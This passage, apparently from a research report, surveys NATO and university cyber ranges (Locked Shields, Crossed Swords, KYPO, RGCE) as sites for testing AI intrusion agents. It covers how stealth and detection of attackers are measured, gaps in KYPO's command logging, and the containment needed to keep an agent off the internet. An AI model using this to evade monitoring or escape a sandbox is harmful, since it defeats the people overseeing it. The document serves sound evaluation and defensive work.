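| Situation and threat reports | 14,714 | 13,782 | 16,267 | 13,989 | 14,251 |
| Forensics | 6,210 | 8,406 | 7,989 | 8,518 | 7,608 |
| Legal and media tasks | 14,300 | 19,172 | 17,009 | 19,145 | 17,418 |
| **Total** | **54,003** | **55,069** | **62,527** | **63,053** | **54,246** |

Team P won the exercise, and Team J finished in the top three. Both had set out to win, while Teams F and H cared more about giving newcomers experience. Team H had twice as many people as Team F but scored only about 1,000 points more.

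More than half of the gap between Team P and Team F came from legal and media tasks. Team P lost only 1,703 fewer points to attacks. Team H did much worse than Team F against the red team but still finished ahead, largely because its lawyers did well. The total score is therefore a poor measure of how well a team can stop an intruder. Anyone using Locked Shields to measure an attacker would have to look at the attack categories alone.

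Teams P and J had rehearsed thoroughly. Team P ran two large internal exercises and automated its first 30 minutes of defence. Team J held hackathons and weekly meetings, and it rebuilt its web applications in isolated containers behind a filter. Team J lost 679 points to web attacks, compared with an average of 2,576. Team F also isolated its web applications but did little to fix their flaws. Attackers couldn't get beyond the applications, and the services stayed up, but the team still lost 2,150 points to defaced pages, leaked data and similar attacks.

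Automation also caused the defenders some trouble. Several of Team J's scripts from the previous year no longer worked because the environment had changed, but the team discovered this in time during a rehearsal. Because of a misunderstanding, nobody ran another script that was meant to stop attacks through users, and the red team's first wave got through. Team P's web filter blocked too many legitimate connections.

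Tammsoo concludes that rehearsal, clear routes for passing on problems, and automation with a manual fallback all helped. The evidence is suggestive at best. He hoped to study all 18 teams, but few responded, and he had only seven interviews, held about nine months after the event. Teams that wanted to win may also have recruited better people, which would explain both their preparation and their scores.

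### The Partners' Run

National teams fill the main exercise, so a university or company can't just sign up. It can more realistically join the rehearsal in March. USTP's *Warm-up for NATO CCDCOE Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026), from a university of applied sciences in Austria, describes 16 teams from companies, universities and defence organisations facing about 6,000 attacks on a simulated national infrastructure. Ungureanu calls the rehearsal the same challenging setting as the main exercise, and teams also have to handle the legal, strategic and communication tasks.

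USTP's team included students, graduates, teachers and staff from two companies. Other teams came from Adelaide University, a group of Hungarian universities, two Spanish universities that formed one team, the Polish Naval Academy and Kapsi, an association of internet users. Siemens, Ericsson, Bitdefender and Telia Estonia also took part. At least six of the 16 teams came from organisations that CCDCOE names as sponsors or partners of the main exercise, so contributing equipment or expertise may help an organisation win a place. It doesn't seem to be required, since USTP and Adelaide aren't on that list.

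The organisers also use the rehearsal's results to improve the environment before the national teams arrive in April. They are probably more open to experiments then than during the main run, since the rehearsal is meant to find out what breaks. One team in 2026 was the Joint AI Research Team, which CCDCOE formed with the Netherlands Defence Academy and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency.

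But all 16 teams were defenders. The Partners' Run lets outsiders take part as a blue team, while a researcher testing an AI intruder would need to join the organisers on the red side. CCDCOE would have to agree to that separately and explain to 16 teams of volunteers that some of their attackers were part of an experiment.

Secrecy would be less of an obstacle. Ottis describes Locked Shields as unclassified and academic access as "limited, but possible". His slides list several doctoral theses that came from research on such exercises, on subjects from automated defence to red-team training. Tammsoo also published detailed scores from an official report, with the team names removed.

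### Which data researchers can download

The Partners' Run has produced two public collections of network traffic. Dijk, Halisdemir and colleagues (2024) released the first, from the 2023 rehearsal, in *LSPR23*. It contains about 16 million network flows (summaries of connections between machines), according to the paper's abstract. The researchers used the red team's records of its own actions to help label about 1.6 million of the flows as malicious. Such labels are rare because nobody knows for certain which connections in ordinary company traffic belong to an intruder.

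As a check on the data, an existing program trained on it to tell malicious flows from harmless ones reached an F1 score of 0.997, against 0.984 in an earlier study that used private Locked Shields data. F1 combines the share of attacks that a program finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The result confirms that the public data is about as usable as the private set. The score may not hold for intruders elsewhere, because one red team with one set of tools produced the attacks.

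The second collection, *Locked Shields Partners Run 24 (LSPR24)* (2025), comes from the Netherlands Defence Academy and armasuisse. It covers 31.6 hours and 20 million flows between 13,000 network addresses. The researchers captured more than 400 GB of traffic, but the download is only 8 GB, so it probably omits most of the raw data. One of its files contains "attack narratives", which a researcher could use to compare an AI agent's sequence of actions with that of a human red team, as long as the model had not trained on the file.

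CCDCOE holds much more data, including five years of scoreboards, network captures, scoring logs and records of red-team activity that the organisers had collected from the main exercise by 2019. Pihelgas hoped to use these to study which defensive strategies work and to detect cheating. The red-team records would be the most valuable part for testing AI agents, since they would provide a human baseline on a known network.

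### What a test of AI agents could reuse

The technical side of Locked Shields would transfer fairly well to testing AI agents. The organisers can already run 16 or more equal copies of a large network at the same time. They can also restore a single machine to its original state during play, and teams lose points when they ask for this. The scoring server sits outside the machines it checks, and its designers have years of experience with players who try to deceive it. The environment also changes from year to year, so a model is less likely to have seen it. These changes would make it harder to compare models tested in different years, unless CCDCOE kept an old version running.

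The people are much harder to borrow for agent tests. A single blue team may have more than 200 members, many of whom prepare for weeks. Simulated users open files and complain about broken services, and judges read the reports. Everyone gathers for two days in April, and a smaller group meets in March. An agent could attack 16 copies at once, but each copy would have different defenders, so it would be hard to separate the effects of luck and opponent strength on the agent's results.

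Another problem is that the exercise has only 16 hours of play. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra typically needed more than twice as long, and even the faster GPT-6.2 Astra would typically have finished just within 16 hours. The networks differ, and an agent in Locked Shields could pursue smaller objectives, but a slow agent would also give the defenders more time to find it.

The results would also need careful interpretation. Blue teams know when the attack will start, so they are more alert than most companies. But they defend an unfamiliar network full of deliberate weaknesses, which is harder than defending their own systems. Nobody has measured which difference has the larger effect.

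A cheaper option would be to save the virtual machines after the blue teams have hardened them and run agents against the copies later. Researchers could repeat the test as often as they liked, on networks that real people had defended in 16 different ways. Nobody would be there to answer the alarms, but the test could still show how much a few hours of competent preparation slows an agent down.

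## How does Crossed Swords train attacking teams?

CCDCOE also runs Crossed Swords, an exercise in which the trainees are the attackers. It began as practice for the Locked Shields red team and now trains military commanders and special forces too. It comes closer than any other existing exercise to what a test of AI intrusion agents would need, because its organisers have tried to show attackers how visible they were to the defence. However, the organisers publish very little about the results.

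### From workshop to joint operation

According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, Crossed Swords started as a fairly simple technical workshop and later added leadership training, legal questions and "cyber-kinetic" operations, in which hackers work with units using physical force. The trainees include penetration testers (people who break into systems with permission to find weaknesses), forensics experts, and specialists who track what is happening on a network.

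Cebul (2018) reported that trainees at the 2018 edition in Latvia had to work out who was behind a cyberattack, launch a stealthy counterattack and coordinate with physical units. They were therefore playing a state that strikes back at an intruder, which gave them a reason to stay hidden that contestants in a hacking contest lack.

CERT.LV, Latvia's cyber incident response team, helped lead the next edition, in Tallinn. The US Air Force calls it the third annual exercise in *AFCYBER teams with allied partners for XS19* (Biermann, 2019), probably not counting the early workshops. *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise* (Cowan, 2019) reports that a military cyber command element and unmanned ground vehicles took part for the first time.

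| Edition | Participants | Countries | Notable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018, Latvia | 80 | 15 | Stealthy counterattacks, work with infrastructure companies |
| Early 2019, Tallinn | more than 100 | 21 | First cyber command element, unmanned ground vehicles |
| 2023 | not given | more than 20 | 400 systems |
| November 2025, Tallinn | about 240 | about 40 | Two cyber headquarters, trial of AI in planning |
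| November 2026, Tallinn | more than 250 | more than 40 | AI agents, link to a special forces exercise |

The 2025 figures come from *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), slides by that year's exercise director and his deputy. *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (2026), from the US military's media service DVIDS, gives the number of countries as about 45 and the start date as 27 October, whereas NATO CCDCOE announced the start on 4 November. The extra week was probably for preparation.

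The 2018 and 2019 editions of Crossed Swords ended a few months before Locked Shields, which is held in spring, whereas the last two were in November. Dall and Hladky still describe the two exercises as aligned, but Crossed Swords now has aims of its own. When the 2025 edition opened, CCDCOE director Tõnis Saar called for a "wartime mentality" in cyberspace that includes strong offensive capabilities (quoted in Estonian World, *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn*, 2025).

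The latest edition of Crossed Swords ran from 2 to 6 November 2026. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) gives the attendance. CCDCOE's announcement says the organisers integrated Crossed Swords with a special operations forces exercise. *NATO Conducted A Cyberattack Exercise Called “Crossed Swords”* (Investment Watch Blog, 2026) preserves the text of the announcement, but also suggests, without evidence, that Crossed Swords was linked to later internet outages.

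### Who defends when the attackers are the trainees?

The Locked Shields red team follows a set plan so that the organisers can compare the blue teams. An exercise that assesses attackers should instead keep its defence the same for each attacking team. Otherwise, the organisers can't tell whether a team was skilful or just had an easy opponent.

Scripted defenders, which are programs with fixed responses to suspicious activity, do this best, but a team that works out their rules can get around them. Human defenders are less consistent, but they are harder to predict and can connect small clues.

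Crossed Swords had human defenders in 2025. Dall and Hladky list threat hunters, who search a network for intruders that have set off no alarm, and specialists who investigate break-ins. The attackers were offensive cyber units under military command and others described in the slides as "volunteers". The organisers were also testing frameworks for such volunteers. Their example was the "IT Army", a name best known from Ukraine's volunteer hackers.

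The Norwegian security firm mnemonic says the 2025 edition of Crossed Swords was the first in which private organisations were integral to planning responses. The firm describes the exercise as mainly offensive, with some defensive operations and some in the information space.

Success in such an exercise depends on the mission. A capture-the-flag player wins by finding the hidden string, however noisily. A military team might gain control of a network and still fail because the enemy noticed an hour too early, or because the ground unit that needed the help wasn't ready. DVIDS lists five objectives for 2025:

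- strategic command and control
- tactical cyber operations
- work across military domains
- partnership between public bodies and companies
- validation of technology

Only the second is mainly about the skill of breaking in. The Estonian Defence Forces led the command headquarters and supplied many of the team leaders, and members of the Maryland National Guard served on those leaders' teams. Even a complete set of scores would therefore reflect the chain of command's performance as much as the hackers'. A Maryland officer said the exercise let his unit "measurably improve" in several areas, including planning and detection, but the DVIDS account includes no measurements.

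### Frankenstack and the problem of visibility

Attackers can usually tell whether a command worked, but not whether the defenders saw it. Some exercises withhold this information on purpose. When Maryland and Estonian forces trained at CR14 in May 2026, the defenders tried not to reveal how or where they were protecting the network, Ames reports. That is realistic, but the attackers learn little about their mistakes unless the two sides compare what they saw afterwards.

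*Frankenstack* (2017), by Markus Kont, Mauno Pihelgas, Bernhards Blumbergs and colleagues, reports that feedback in earlier editions of Crossed Swords came too slowly and that players didn't understand how visible their actions were. To address this, Kont and his colleagues built a modular system from open-source monitoring tools and used it in the 2017 edition to give the red team feedback in near real time.

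The researchers evaluated Frankenstack through interviews and an online survey of participants. They considered it a success and recommended real-time feedback for future exercises. But a survey shows only whether people found the feedback useful. To find out whether it made them stealthier, the researchers would have had to compare results with and without feedback, using either similar teams or the same team on two equally difficult networks.

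Small improvements in stealth can matter a lot in a long attack. Suppose defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing each step. An attacker who needs 32 steps, the number on AISI's range The Last Ones, would have about a 19% chance (0.95<sup>32</sup>) of staying unnoticed. If practice reduced the risk to 2% per step, that chance would rise to about 52%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally risky, and a red team that knows which of its habits are most likely to be noticed can work on those first.

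Alerts are an imperfect measure of how visible an attack is. An action may trigger no alert because the attacker was careful or because the machine had no sensor. Security staff may also overlook a correct alert among hundreds of false ones. Organisers who want to judge stealth should therefore record separately when the software first raised an alert, when a person first recognised the intrusion, and when the defenders responded.

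### AI in the 2025 and 2026 editions

The organisers first tried AI in planning. In 2025 they ran freely available language models on their own small server and gave them the exercise scenario, descriptions of the countries involved, and NATO's planning directive and cyber doctrine. When a planner asked a question, software searched these documents for relevant passages and passed them to the model. Participants planned first without AI and then with it.

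Dall and Hladky say the models produced in seconds what would have taken people several hours to compile, although an expert still had to check for errors and gaps. This is weak evidence that AI improves planning, because the participants already knew the material when they started the second round and the slides don't compare the quality of the plans. The trial also didn't involve AI break-ins. But it showed one way to use a model without connecting it to a developer's servers, at least for work that a small model can do.

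DVIDS reports that the Maryland airmen also used "AI-driven cyber tools" that year, without naming the tools or explaining how independently they worked.

The 2026 edition added training in which participants built, deployed and assessed their own AI agents for cyber operations, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. They used Daybreak, a programme through which OpenAI gives approved security teams access to its models. Tucker (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, that OpenAI helped the NATO operators.

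OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* presents Daybreak as a tool that trusted defenders use to find weaknesses and test fixes, while Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, describes it as part of offensive training. Both accounts can be right, since attacking a system and repairing it both start with finding a weakness.

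OpenAI emphasised that humans kept oversight of the agents, which could mean that participants approved each step or only that they could stop an agent that went wrong. Anyone testing an AI intrusion agent needs to know which, because if a person approves each step, the results partly reflect that person's judgement. The public accounts don't cover how far the agents got, whether the threat hunters noticed them, or how they compared with human attackers.

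The exercise must have had some connection to OpenAI's servers, unless the company made a special arrangement. If so, CCDCOE has already had to deal with the fourth requirement, connecting a model without opening the range. The Irish Times reported that AI played only a peripheral role in Cyber Coalition, which ran on CR14 about a month later.

### Grading an AI attacker in the same way

AISI counted how many steps each model completed on The Last Ones, where agents faced no consequences for setting off alarms. Feedback like Frankenstack's would add a second score for detection. If two agents both completed 20 of the 32 steps, but the first triggered an alert at step 3 and the second at step 18, they would be equal by AISI's count. Against a competent security team, the first would probably have lost its access before it did any damage.

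Testers would have to decide whether the agent may see the alerts. Human trainees see them because they are there to learn. An agent that sees them can change its methods during the run, so its result would reflect help that a real intruder rarely has. The simplest solution is to record every alert but hide it from the agent. Testers could also add a second set of runs with the alerts visible and compare the two sets to see how quickly the agent adapts.

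The second set is riskier because records that pair an attacker's actions with the alerts they caused would be good training material for a model that evades detection. A tester should therefore protect them more carefully than ordinary logs. The same concern may help explain why CCDCOE publishes so little about Crossed Swords, although the organisers haven't given that as a reason.

Tests could also use scripted defenders first and human defenders second. Many runs against identical software would give a stable measure of how easily an agent is detected. A few runs against threat hunters would then test whether people catch what the software misses. Crossed Swords has the people for the second step, but the exercise lasts only about a week and they are busy with their own training.

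Outside researchers can't simply sign up for Crossed Swords. States, including some outside NATO, supply most of the attackers. Companies have joined as partners in protecting critical infrastructure (mnemonic) or as suppliers (OpenAI). Joining as a supplier looks like the most promising route for someone who wants to test an agent, but they would need consent from CCDCOE and probably from the participating countries.

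Dall and Hladky marked their slides unclassified and used only unclassified documents in the AI trial, so some material from Crossed Swords may be publishable. However, there is no public dataset from the exercise like the labelled network traffic from the Locked Shields rehearsals, and there are no detailed scores like those Tammsoo published. Its method is therefore the easiest part to reuse. Frankenstack is open source, and a laboratory could build a similar system on its own range, though it would have to replace much of the 2017 software and write new detection rules.

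## How does the Czech KYPO platform build a range, and what replaced it?

A laboratory that can't get a place in the Tallinn exercises can build its own range with KYPO, free software from Masaryk University in Brno, Czechia. A user describes a network in a few text files, and KYPO builds as many identical copies as the available servers can hold. The university has stopped developing KYPO and refers users to a successor, the CyberRangeCZ Platform.

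### From research project to CyberRangeCZ

KYPO is short for the Czech term for "cybernetic polygon", where "polygon" means a military training ground. According to Masaryk University's *10th anniversary of the KYPO Cyber Range Platform* (2023), the idea came from the university's incident response team, which kept getting calls for help and saw how few security experts there were. The team took it to the national cyber security agency, NÚKIB, and the Ministry of the Interior began funding the project in 2013.

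In 2015 the university and NÚKIB used KYPO for the first Cyber Czech, a national exercise that resembles a small Locked Shields. *Traffic and log data captured during a cyber defense exercise* (Tovarňák, Špaček and Vykopal, 2020) describes the March 2019 edition. Twenty people from Czech public bodies and critical infrastructure formed five blue teams of four. They spent the first day exploring their networks and fixing vulnerabilities. On the second day a red team from NÚKIB and the university attacked for six hours without a break, using weaknesses it had planted beforehand. Other staff played employees who needed the services to work.

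The blue teams had identical networks, and a central gateway translated their addresses so that each team seemed to be alone on the internet. The red team could switch between 28 ranges of internet addresses, so blocking a single address didn't stop it. A separate management network let the support staff repair machines and collect scoring data while the attacks disrupted the main network.

The gateway also connected the exercise to the real internet, so anyone testing AI agents would have to close or strictly filter that connection.

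In November 2020, Masaryk University released KYPO as open-source software through CONCORDIA, an EU project with more than 50 partners (CONCORDIA, 2020). Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The developers added support for Windows machines in 2021 (Masaryk University, *New release of KYPO CRP brings support for Windows machines*, 2021). Release 22.12, in January 2023, added adaptive training, which matches the tasks to each trainee's ability (Masaryk University, *New release of KYPO CRP makes training preparation easier*, 2023).

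CONCORDIA ended in March 2023. A month later the university was looking into a foundation to govern and finance KYPO, and hoped to make the platform run on Amazon's cloud. It had also begun using the name CyberRangecz for its exercise and testing services, which ran on KYPO.

The software has since taken over that name. Masaryk University's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform* states that active development of KYPO has ended, that its code and documentation remain open, and that the "enhanced" CyberRangeCZ Platform maintains compatibility. The announcement doesn't list the enhancements or name a funder, a licence or a current release. The shared name suggests that the same team maintains it. KYPO's MIT licence allows later versions to carry different conditions, so the successor's licence may differ.

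KYPO's software won't change between runs of an experiment, which is an advantage, but nobody is actively fixing its security holes, which is a serious drawback in a system that has to contain an intruder. A new project should therefore start with CyberRangeCZ, after checking its licence and how recently its code has changed. The text below describes KYPO, and scenarios written for it should still work on CyberRangeCZ.

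### A six-machine network, step by step

KYPO stores each scenario as a folder in Git, a system that keeps every past version of a file. According to Masaryk University's *Sandbox Definition*, the folder contains a topology file that lists the machines and networks, and a provisioning folder with instructions for configuring them.

Suppose a tester wants to copy a very small company with a web server, a database, an office PC and a Windows server that manages staff accounts. The intruder starts on a machine outside the company, and a router connects everything. The table gives each of these machines a size from the standard list in Masaryk University's *Topology Definition*. KYPO itself adds the last machine in the table. *A Practical Evaluation of KYPO Cyber Range Capacity and Resource Constraints* (Bokri, 2025) reports that machine's size from a working installation.

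| Machine | Operating system | Network | Virtual processors | Memory (GB) | Disk (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's machine | Kali Linux | outside | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Web server | Debian Linux | web | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Database | Debian Linux | office | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Office PC | Windows 10 | office | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Account server | Windows Server 2019 | office | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Router | Debian Linux | all three | 1 | 2 | 20 |
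| Management machine | Debian Linux | management | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| **One sandbox** | | | **10** | **20** | **197** |
| **Ten sandboxes** | | | **100** | **200** | **1,970** |

The author starts with the topology file. These are the lines for the web server and its network:

```yaml
hosts:
  - name: web-server
    base_box:
      image: debian-10-x86_64
      mgmt_user: debian
    flavor: csirtmu.tiny1x2

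networks:
  - name: web
    cidr: 10.10.20.0/24
    accessible_by_user: False

net_mappings:
  - host: web-server
    network: web
    ip: 10.10.20.5
```

The first block specifies a Debian machine with one processor and 2 GB of memory. The second creates a network that the user can't enter directly, and the third connects the machine to it. In this example the user could directly enter only the outside network, so an intruder would have to break into everything else.

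The `image` line refers to a disk copy with a bare operating system. The university makes these images with Packer, which produces identical images from one configuration file. Its published list dates from April 2021 and includes Debian 10 and a 2019 version of Kali Linux, which comes with attack tools. Systems that old have many known flaws that the scenario's author never intended. A tester should build newer images, because an agent might otherwise succeed through a flaw that an up-to-date company would have patched.

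KYPO then translates the topology into a template for OpenStack, the free cloud software that Open Cyber Range can also use, and OpenStack creates the machines and networks. Masaryk University's *Topology Instance* describes three machines that KYPO adds for its own use, which are a management node, an entry node for users, and a border router that links the scenario's routers. Bokri's sandboxes had only the management node, so the table counts one. With all three, each the size of that management node, ten sandboxes would need 120 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory.

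At this point the six machines are running, but the web server has no website and the intended weaknesses are missing. Ansible, a tool that runs a list of configuration tasks in order, installs the programs, creates the accounts and adds the weaknesses. The author can also define variables from which KYPO generates a different correct answer for each sandbox. Trainees therefore can't copy one another's answers, although the steps for finding them stay the same.

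The instructor gives KYPO the address of the Git repository and the exact revision to use, then asks for a pool of sandboxes. *Scalable Learning Environments for Teaching Cybersecurity Hands-on* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2021) reports that the pool for a class usually has one sandbox per student and a few spares. A tester would ask for a pool of ten. Fixing the revision keeps the scenario's files the same from run to run, but the programs that Ansible downloads need fixed versions too, as Open Cyber Range's packages do.

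### Levels, access and teardown

A separate file, the training definition, contains the trainees' instructions and divides the exercise into levels. Some levels contain background information or questions, and others contain a task. To move on from a task, trainees must enter the right answer, usually a string they can find only by solving the task. They can view hints and complete solutions, but usually lose points if they do.

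In the example, the levels could be finding the web server, getting into it, and copying a record from the database. That would suit a class but help an AI agent too much, because each level reveals the next step of the attack. AISI avoided this on Zero Energy by not building in an official route. A tester using KYPO could write a single level that gives only the final goal, then use the logs to work out how far the agent got.

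The instructor then creates a training instance, which combines a training definition with a pool and sets the start and end times. KYPO issues an access token for the instance. A trainee enters the token on the web portal, receives an unused sandbox, and works in the browser or through SSH, an encrypted remote command line.

SSH is also a simple way to connect an AI model to the sandbox. The agent's software could run outside the sandbox, call the model from there and send only commands inside, so the sandbox would need no connection to the model's developer. But KYPO's routers can carry traffic from the scenario's machines to the internet, so the tester would have to block that traffic and check the block before every series of runs.

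After the session, the instructor deletes the sandboxes to free the cloud's memory and disk space. A new pool built from the same revision gives the next run clean machines, which meets the first of the eight requirements. KYPO keeps the logs outside the sandboxes, so they remain available after the deletion.

### Will ten sandboxes fit on one server?

Masaryk University says real use requires at least a small virtual machine and one server with 16 processors, 128 GB of memory and 2 TB of disk. Ten copies of the example network need 200 GB of memory, so that server would hold five or six at most.

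In November 2025, Bokri tested KYPO at the Belgian laboratory Cylab on a server with 56 processors, about 250 GB of memory and a 1.7 TB disk. Each sandbox had three small machines and a management node, which together needed 4 virtual processors, 4 GB of memory and 41 GB of disk. Thirty sandboxes took 120 virtual processors, 120 GB of memory and 1,230 GB of disk. The disk filled up first because it also held the platform's own machines and the system images. KYPO stayed stable, and every participant reached a sandbox.

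The 120 virtual processors shared 56 real ones without trouble. Trainees spend much of their time reading and thinking, so their machines are often idle. An AI agent works almost without pause and may start heavy jobs such as password guessing. If ten agents compete for the same processors, some could run more slowly than others, and a time limit would affect them unequally. A tester should give each sandbox its full share of processors.

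Vykopal and colleagues list a cloud of tens of servers as the required hardware, far more than the university's minimum. They were probably planning for several large classes at once. They also warn that other people's computing jobs on a shared cloud can make a training session unstable.

### What the logs miss

KYPO records the commands that trainees type and their progress on the web portal, such as wrong answers and requests for hints. Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2021) explain how it records the commands in *Toolset for Collecting Shell Commands and Its Application in Hands-on Cybersecurity Training*. Each Linux machine logs a command, the time, the folder and the sandbox number just before running it. The machine sends the record straight to central storage over the management network, so an intruder who later alters the local copy can't change the central one.

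The logging method doesn't record a command's output, whether the command worked, network traffic or changes to files, and the 2021 version ran only on Linux. Someone with administrator rights can switch it off, which the researchers considered tolerable because the instructor would notice that the logs had stopped. In a test of an intruder, though, administrator rights are usually the goal, so logging may stop at an important point in the attack.

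Švábenský and colleagues logged commands with a feature of Bash, the standard Linux command line, that works only in interactive sessions. It therefore doesn't record commands inside a script or commands that an agent sends one at a time without opening a session. The software that runs an agent normally keeps its own record of commands and results. A tester should use that record as the main log and add network sensors to check it.

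### Cyber Sandbox Creator, the laptop version

Masaryk University also offers a smaller tool, *Cyber Sandbox Creator*, that needs no cloud. It builds virtual machines on an ordinary computer using VirtualBox, which is free, and two automation tools, Vagrant and Ansible. It reads the same kind of topology file as KYPO, and the student creates the whole network with one command.

According to Vykopal and colleagues, a laptop can hold about five machines. The example network is slightly too big because it has six, which need 18 GB of memory on top of what the laptop itself uses. It might fit with smaller machines.

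Teachers at Masaryk University have used Cyber Sandbox Creator in classes of 10 to 200 students, each on their own computer, while their KYPO classes usually have 10 to 30. However, teachers using Cyber Sandbox Creator have to solve installation problems on many kinds of laptop. Students can also read the files that define the sandbox, including the planted weaknesses, so the university uses KYPO for exams and competitions.

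An AI agent with access to the laptop could read the same files. VirtualBox would also be the main barrier between the agent and the laptop's data and network connection. Cyber Sandbox Creator is therefore better for writing and debugging a scenario than for testing an intruder. Once the scenario works, the author can move the same files to KYPO, which uses almost identical system images.

Testers can first try the full platform with Masaryk University's *kypo-lite*, which puts OpenStack and KYPO on one computer with 8 processors, 48 GB of memory and 250 GB of disk. The instructions advise against using it for real workloads because it is slow and relies on nested virtual machines, which also caused problems for AISI on Zero Energy.

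### Research on trainees' commands

KYPO has given researchers an unusually detailed record of how people attack a small network. In a small early study, Švábenský and colleagues collected 4,439 commands from 50 students in four sessions of about two hours, some on KYPO and some on Cyber Sandbox Creator. Another, *Evaluating Two Approaches to Assessing Student Progress in Cybersecurity Exercises* (2021), used 2,382 commands from 20 participants in a remote summer school on KYPO, alongside data from another teaching platform.

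Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2022), in *Student Assessment in Cybersecurity Training Automated by Pattern Mining and Clustering*, then tried to automate the assessment, using 8,834 commands from 113 trainees in 18 sessions. Pattern mining looks for commands that often occur together or in the same order, and clustering groups trainees who behave alike. Pattern mining worked well for finding which tools trainees used and when. Clustering showed that many trainees get stuck on the same problems. One student, for example, ran a password-cracking tool 24 times in about five minutes, often with the same wrong settings, then stopped for four minutes and got it right.

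Such methods could help analyse AI agents, which can also repeat a failing command many times. But the timing needs a different interpretation, because a trainee may pause while getting help from a friend, whereas an agent may pause only because its connection to the model is slow.

The adaptive version of KYPO uses similar data during the session. *Smart Environment for Adaptive Learning of Cybersecurity Skills* (2023) reports on 86 students who entered 8,332 commands. The system chose a suitable task for each student based on their earlier commands and answers. A tester should leave this feature off, because results from agents that received different tasks would not be comparable.

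*Hands-on cybersecurity training behavior data for process mining* (Ošlejšek, Macák and Dočkalová Burská, 2023) provides the most useful data for a human baseline, with 11,757 events from two groups of computer science students at Masaryk University. The first group had almost a month and could start whenever they liked, and 52 of the 73 participants finished every task. The second group of 48 students (42 according to the abstract) had two hours under supervision. Students entered an average of about 70 commands each in the first group and about 94 in the second.

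An agent could attempt the same tasks on the same network, and its command count would be easy to compare with the students'. The students are a weak baseline, though, because the first group includes only people who finished and none of them were professional attackers.

Tovarňák and colleagues published a larger dataset from Cyber Czech, with 469,113 summaries of network connections and about 9 million log entries from Linux and Windows machines. Its network data covers only traffic between each blue team's network and the simulated internet, so an attacker's moves between machines inside a team's network appear only in those machines' logs. The dataset would still be useful for testing intrusion detection software because it includes the red team's attack schedule.

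### What KYPO lacks as a test site for AI agents

A tester using KYPO could install defensive software through Ansible but would have to find human defenders elsewhere. The defenders in NÚKIB's Cyber Czech exercise took part for two days and did not come with the software. CONCORDIA's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform* says that the open-source release concentrates on teaching students and professionals, and that support for defence exercises might follow if enough users wanted it.

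Most published scenarios are also small. Locust 3302, the game that Ošlejšek and colleagues' data comes from, has three machines, and the example in KYPO's documentation has two machines and two routers. A sandbox can be larger as long as the cloud has room, but somebody has to write the larger network, which is slow, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

Public scenarios are also a problem because a language model may have trained on them. Ošlejšek and colleagues' download includes the tasks, the answers and a step-by-step reference solution, which are useful to teachers and anyone repeating the experiment. Giving each sandbox a different answer wouldn't help much, because a model that remembers the method can still find the new answer. A tester should write a private scenario with different machines and weaknesses, and could use the published one as a comparison. A much better score on the published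 scenario would suggest that the model had memorised the solution.

To use KYPO, a tester has to run or rent an OpenStack cloud. Masaryk University's *kypo-crp-tf-deployment* lists OpenStack versions released between 2019 and 2022 and says only that newer ones may work. Outside groups that have managed this include Brno University of Technology, the Swedish Defence Research Agency and Cylab. Estonia's Open Cyber Range software takes similar work.

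A tester without the staff for this could ask Masaryk University for help. Its *KYPO Cybersecurity Services* offers the platform, exercises and training to outsiders, and KYPO's website invites proposals for joint research.

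## How does Finland's RGCE imitate the whole internet?

Finland's Realistic Global Cyber Environment (RGCE) is a closed private cloud with a miniature internet inside. The organisations under attack connect to this internet as they would to the real one. Real intruders use the internet to rent servers, register domain names, send deceptive emails and read about their targets, but in the KYPO example the only thing outside the small company's network is the intruder's own machine. JYVSECTEC, a cyber security centre at Jamk University of Applied Sciences in Jyväskylä, built and runs RGCE.

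Most cyber ranges don't try to imitate the whole internet. In a study completed in 2020, Jamk found 39 ranges in Europe, seven of them in Finland, and few modelled realistic use of the internet. Jamk was partly surveying its own competitors, but the result is plausible because an imitation internet is expensive and many classes don't need one.

Karjalainen's *Pedagogical Basis of Live Cybersecurity Exercises* (2021) reprints a paper, written with Tero Kokkonen, that proposes the name "cyber arena" for larger ranges. The paper sorts ranges by whether they copy one organisation, several that depend on each other, or, in larger ranges, the structure of the internet with companies attached, with or without the services that run over it. A cyber arena should copy most of these at once. AISI's The Last Ones copies a single corporate network, so it belongs to the simplest type.

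### The layers of the copy

*Requirements for technical environment of cyber security exercises* (Vatanen, 2015), a master's thesis that JYVSECTEC commissioned, gives a detailed design for such a range, with 35 requirements. The thesis is a specification, so it doesn't prove that JYVSECTEC built every item, but shorter descriptions of RGCE confirm the main layers. *RGCE Cyber Arena*, an entry on the Finnish research portal Tiedejatutkimus.fi, mentions a simulated internet, organisations from various industries, and users whom the operators control from one central system.

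The bottom layer is routing. The real internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, each with its own number, and many belong to internet providers. They use a protocol called BGP to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. Vatanen asks for several imitation providers with real network numbers, real public addresses and routers that run standard BGP. Networks often accept what their neighbours announce, so a false announcement can pull a victim's traffic through an attacker's equipment. A range needs separate providers to stage that attack. Vatanen also wants connections slower than real ones, so that a modest flood of traffic can overload a target.

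The next layer is the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as web addresses into numerical addresses. DNS has root servers at the top, then servers for endings such as .fi, then servers for each organisation. Vatanen's design copies all three levels and spreads them across the imitation providers. It also includes common time servers, which make it easier to compare logs from different machines.

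A browser trusts a website if a recognised authority has signed the site's certificate. RGCE therefore needs its own root certificate authority, and every machine in the range has to trust it from the start. Otherwise each visit to an imitation bank or news site would produce a security warning, and trainees would learn to ignore warnings.

RGCE also imitates websites. Vatanen lists news sites, social media, forums, email and cloud storage, along with places where criminals meet, such as underground forums and hidden sites on the Tor network. Organisers can use the imitation news sites to put pressure on defenders during an attack. An attacker can also plant malicious code on a news site and wait for the company's staff to visit.

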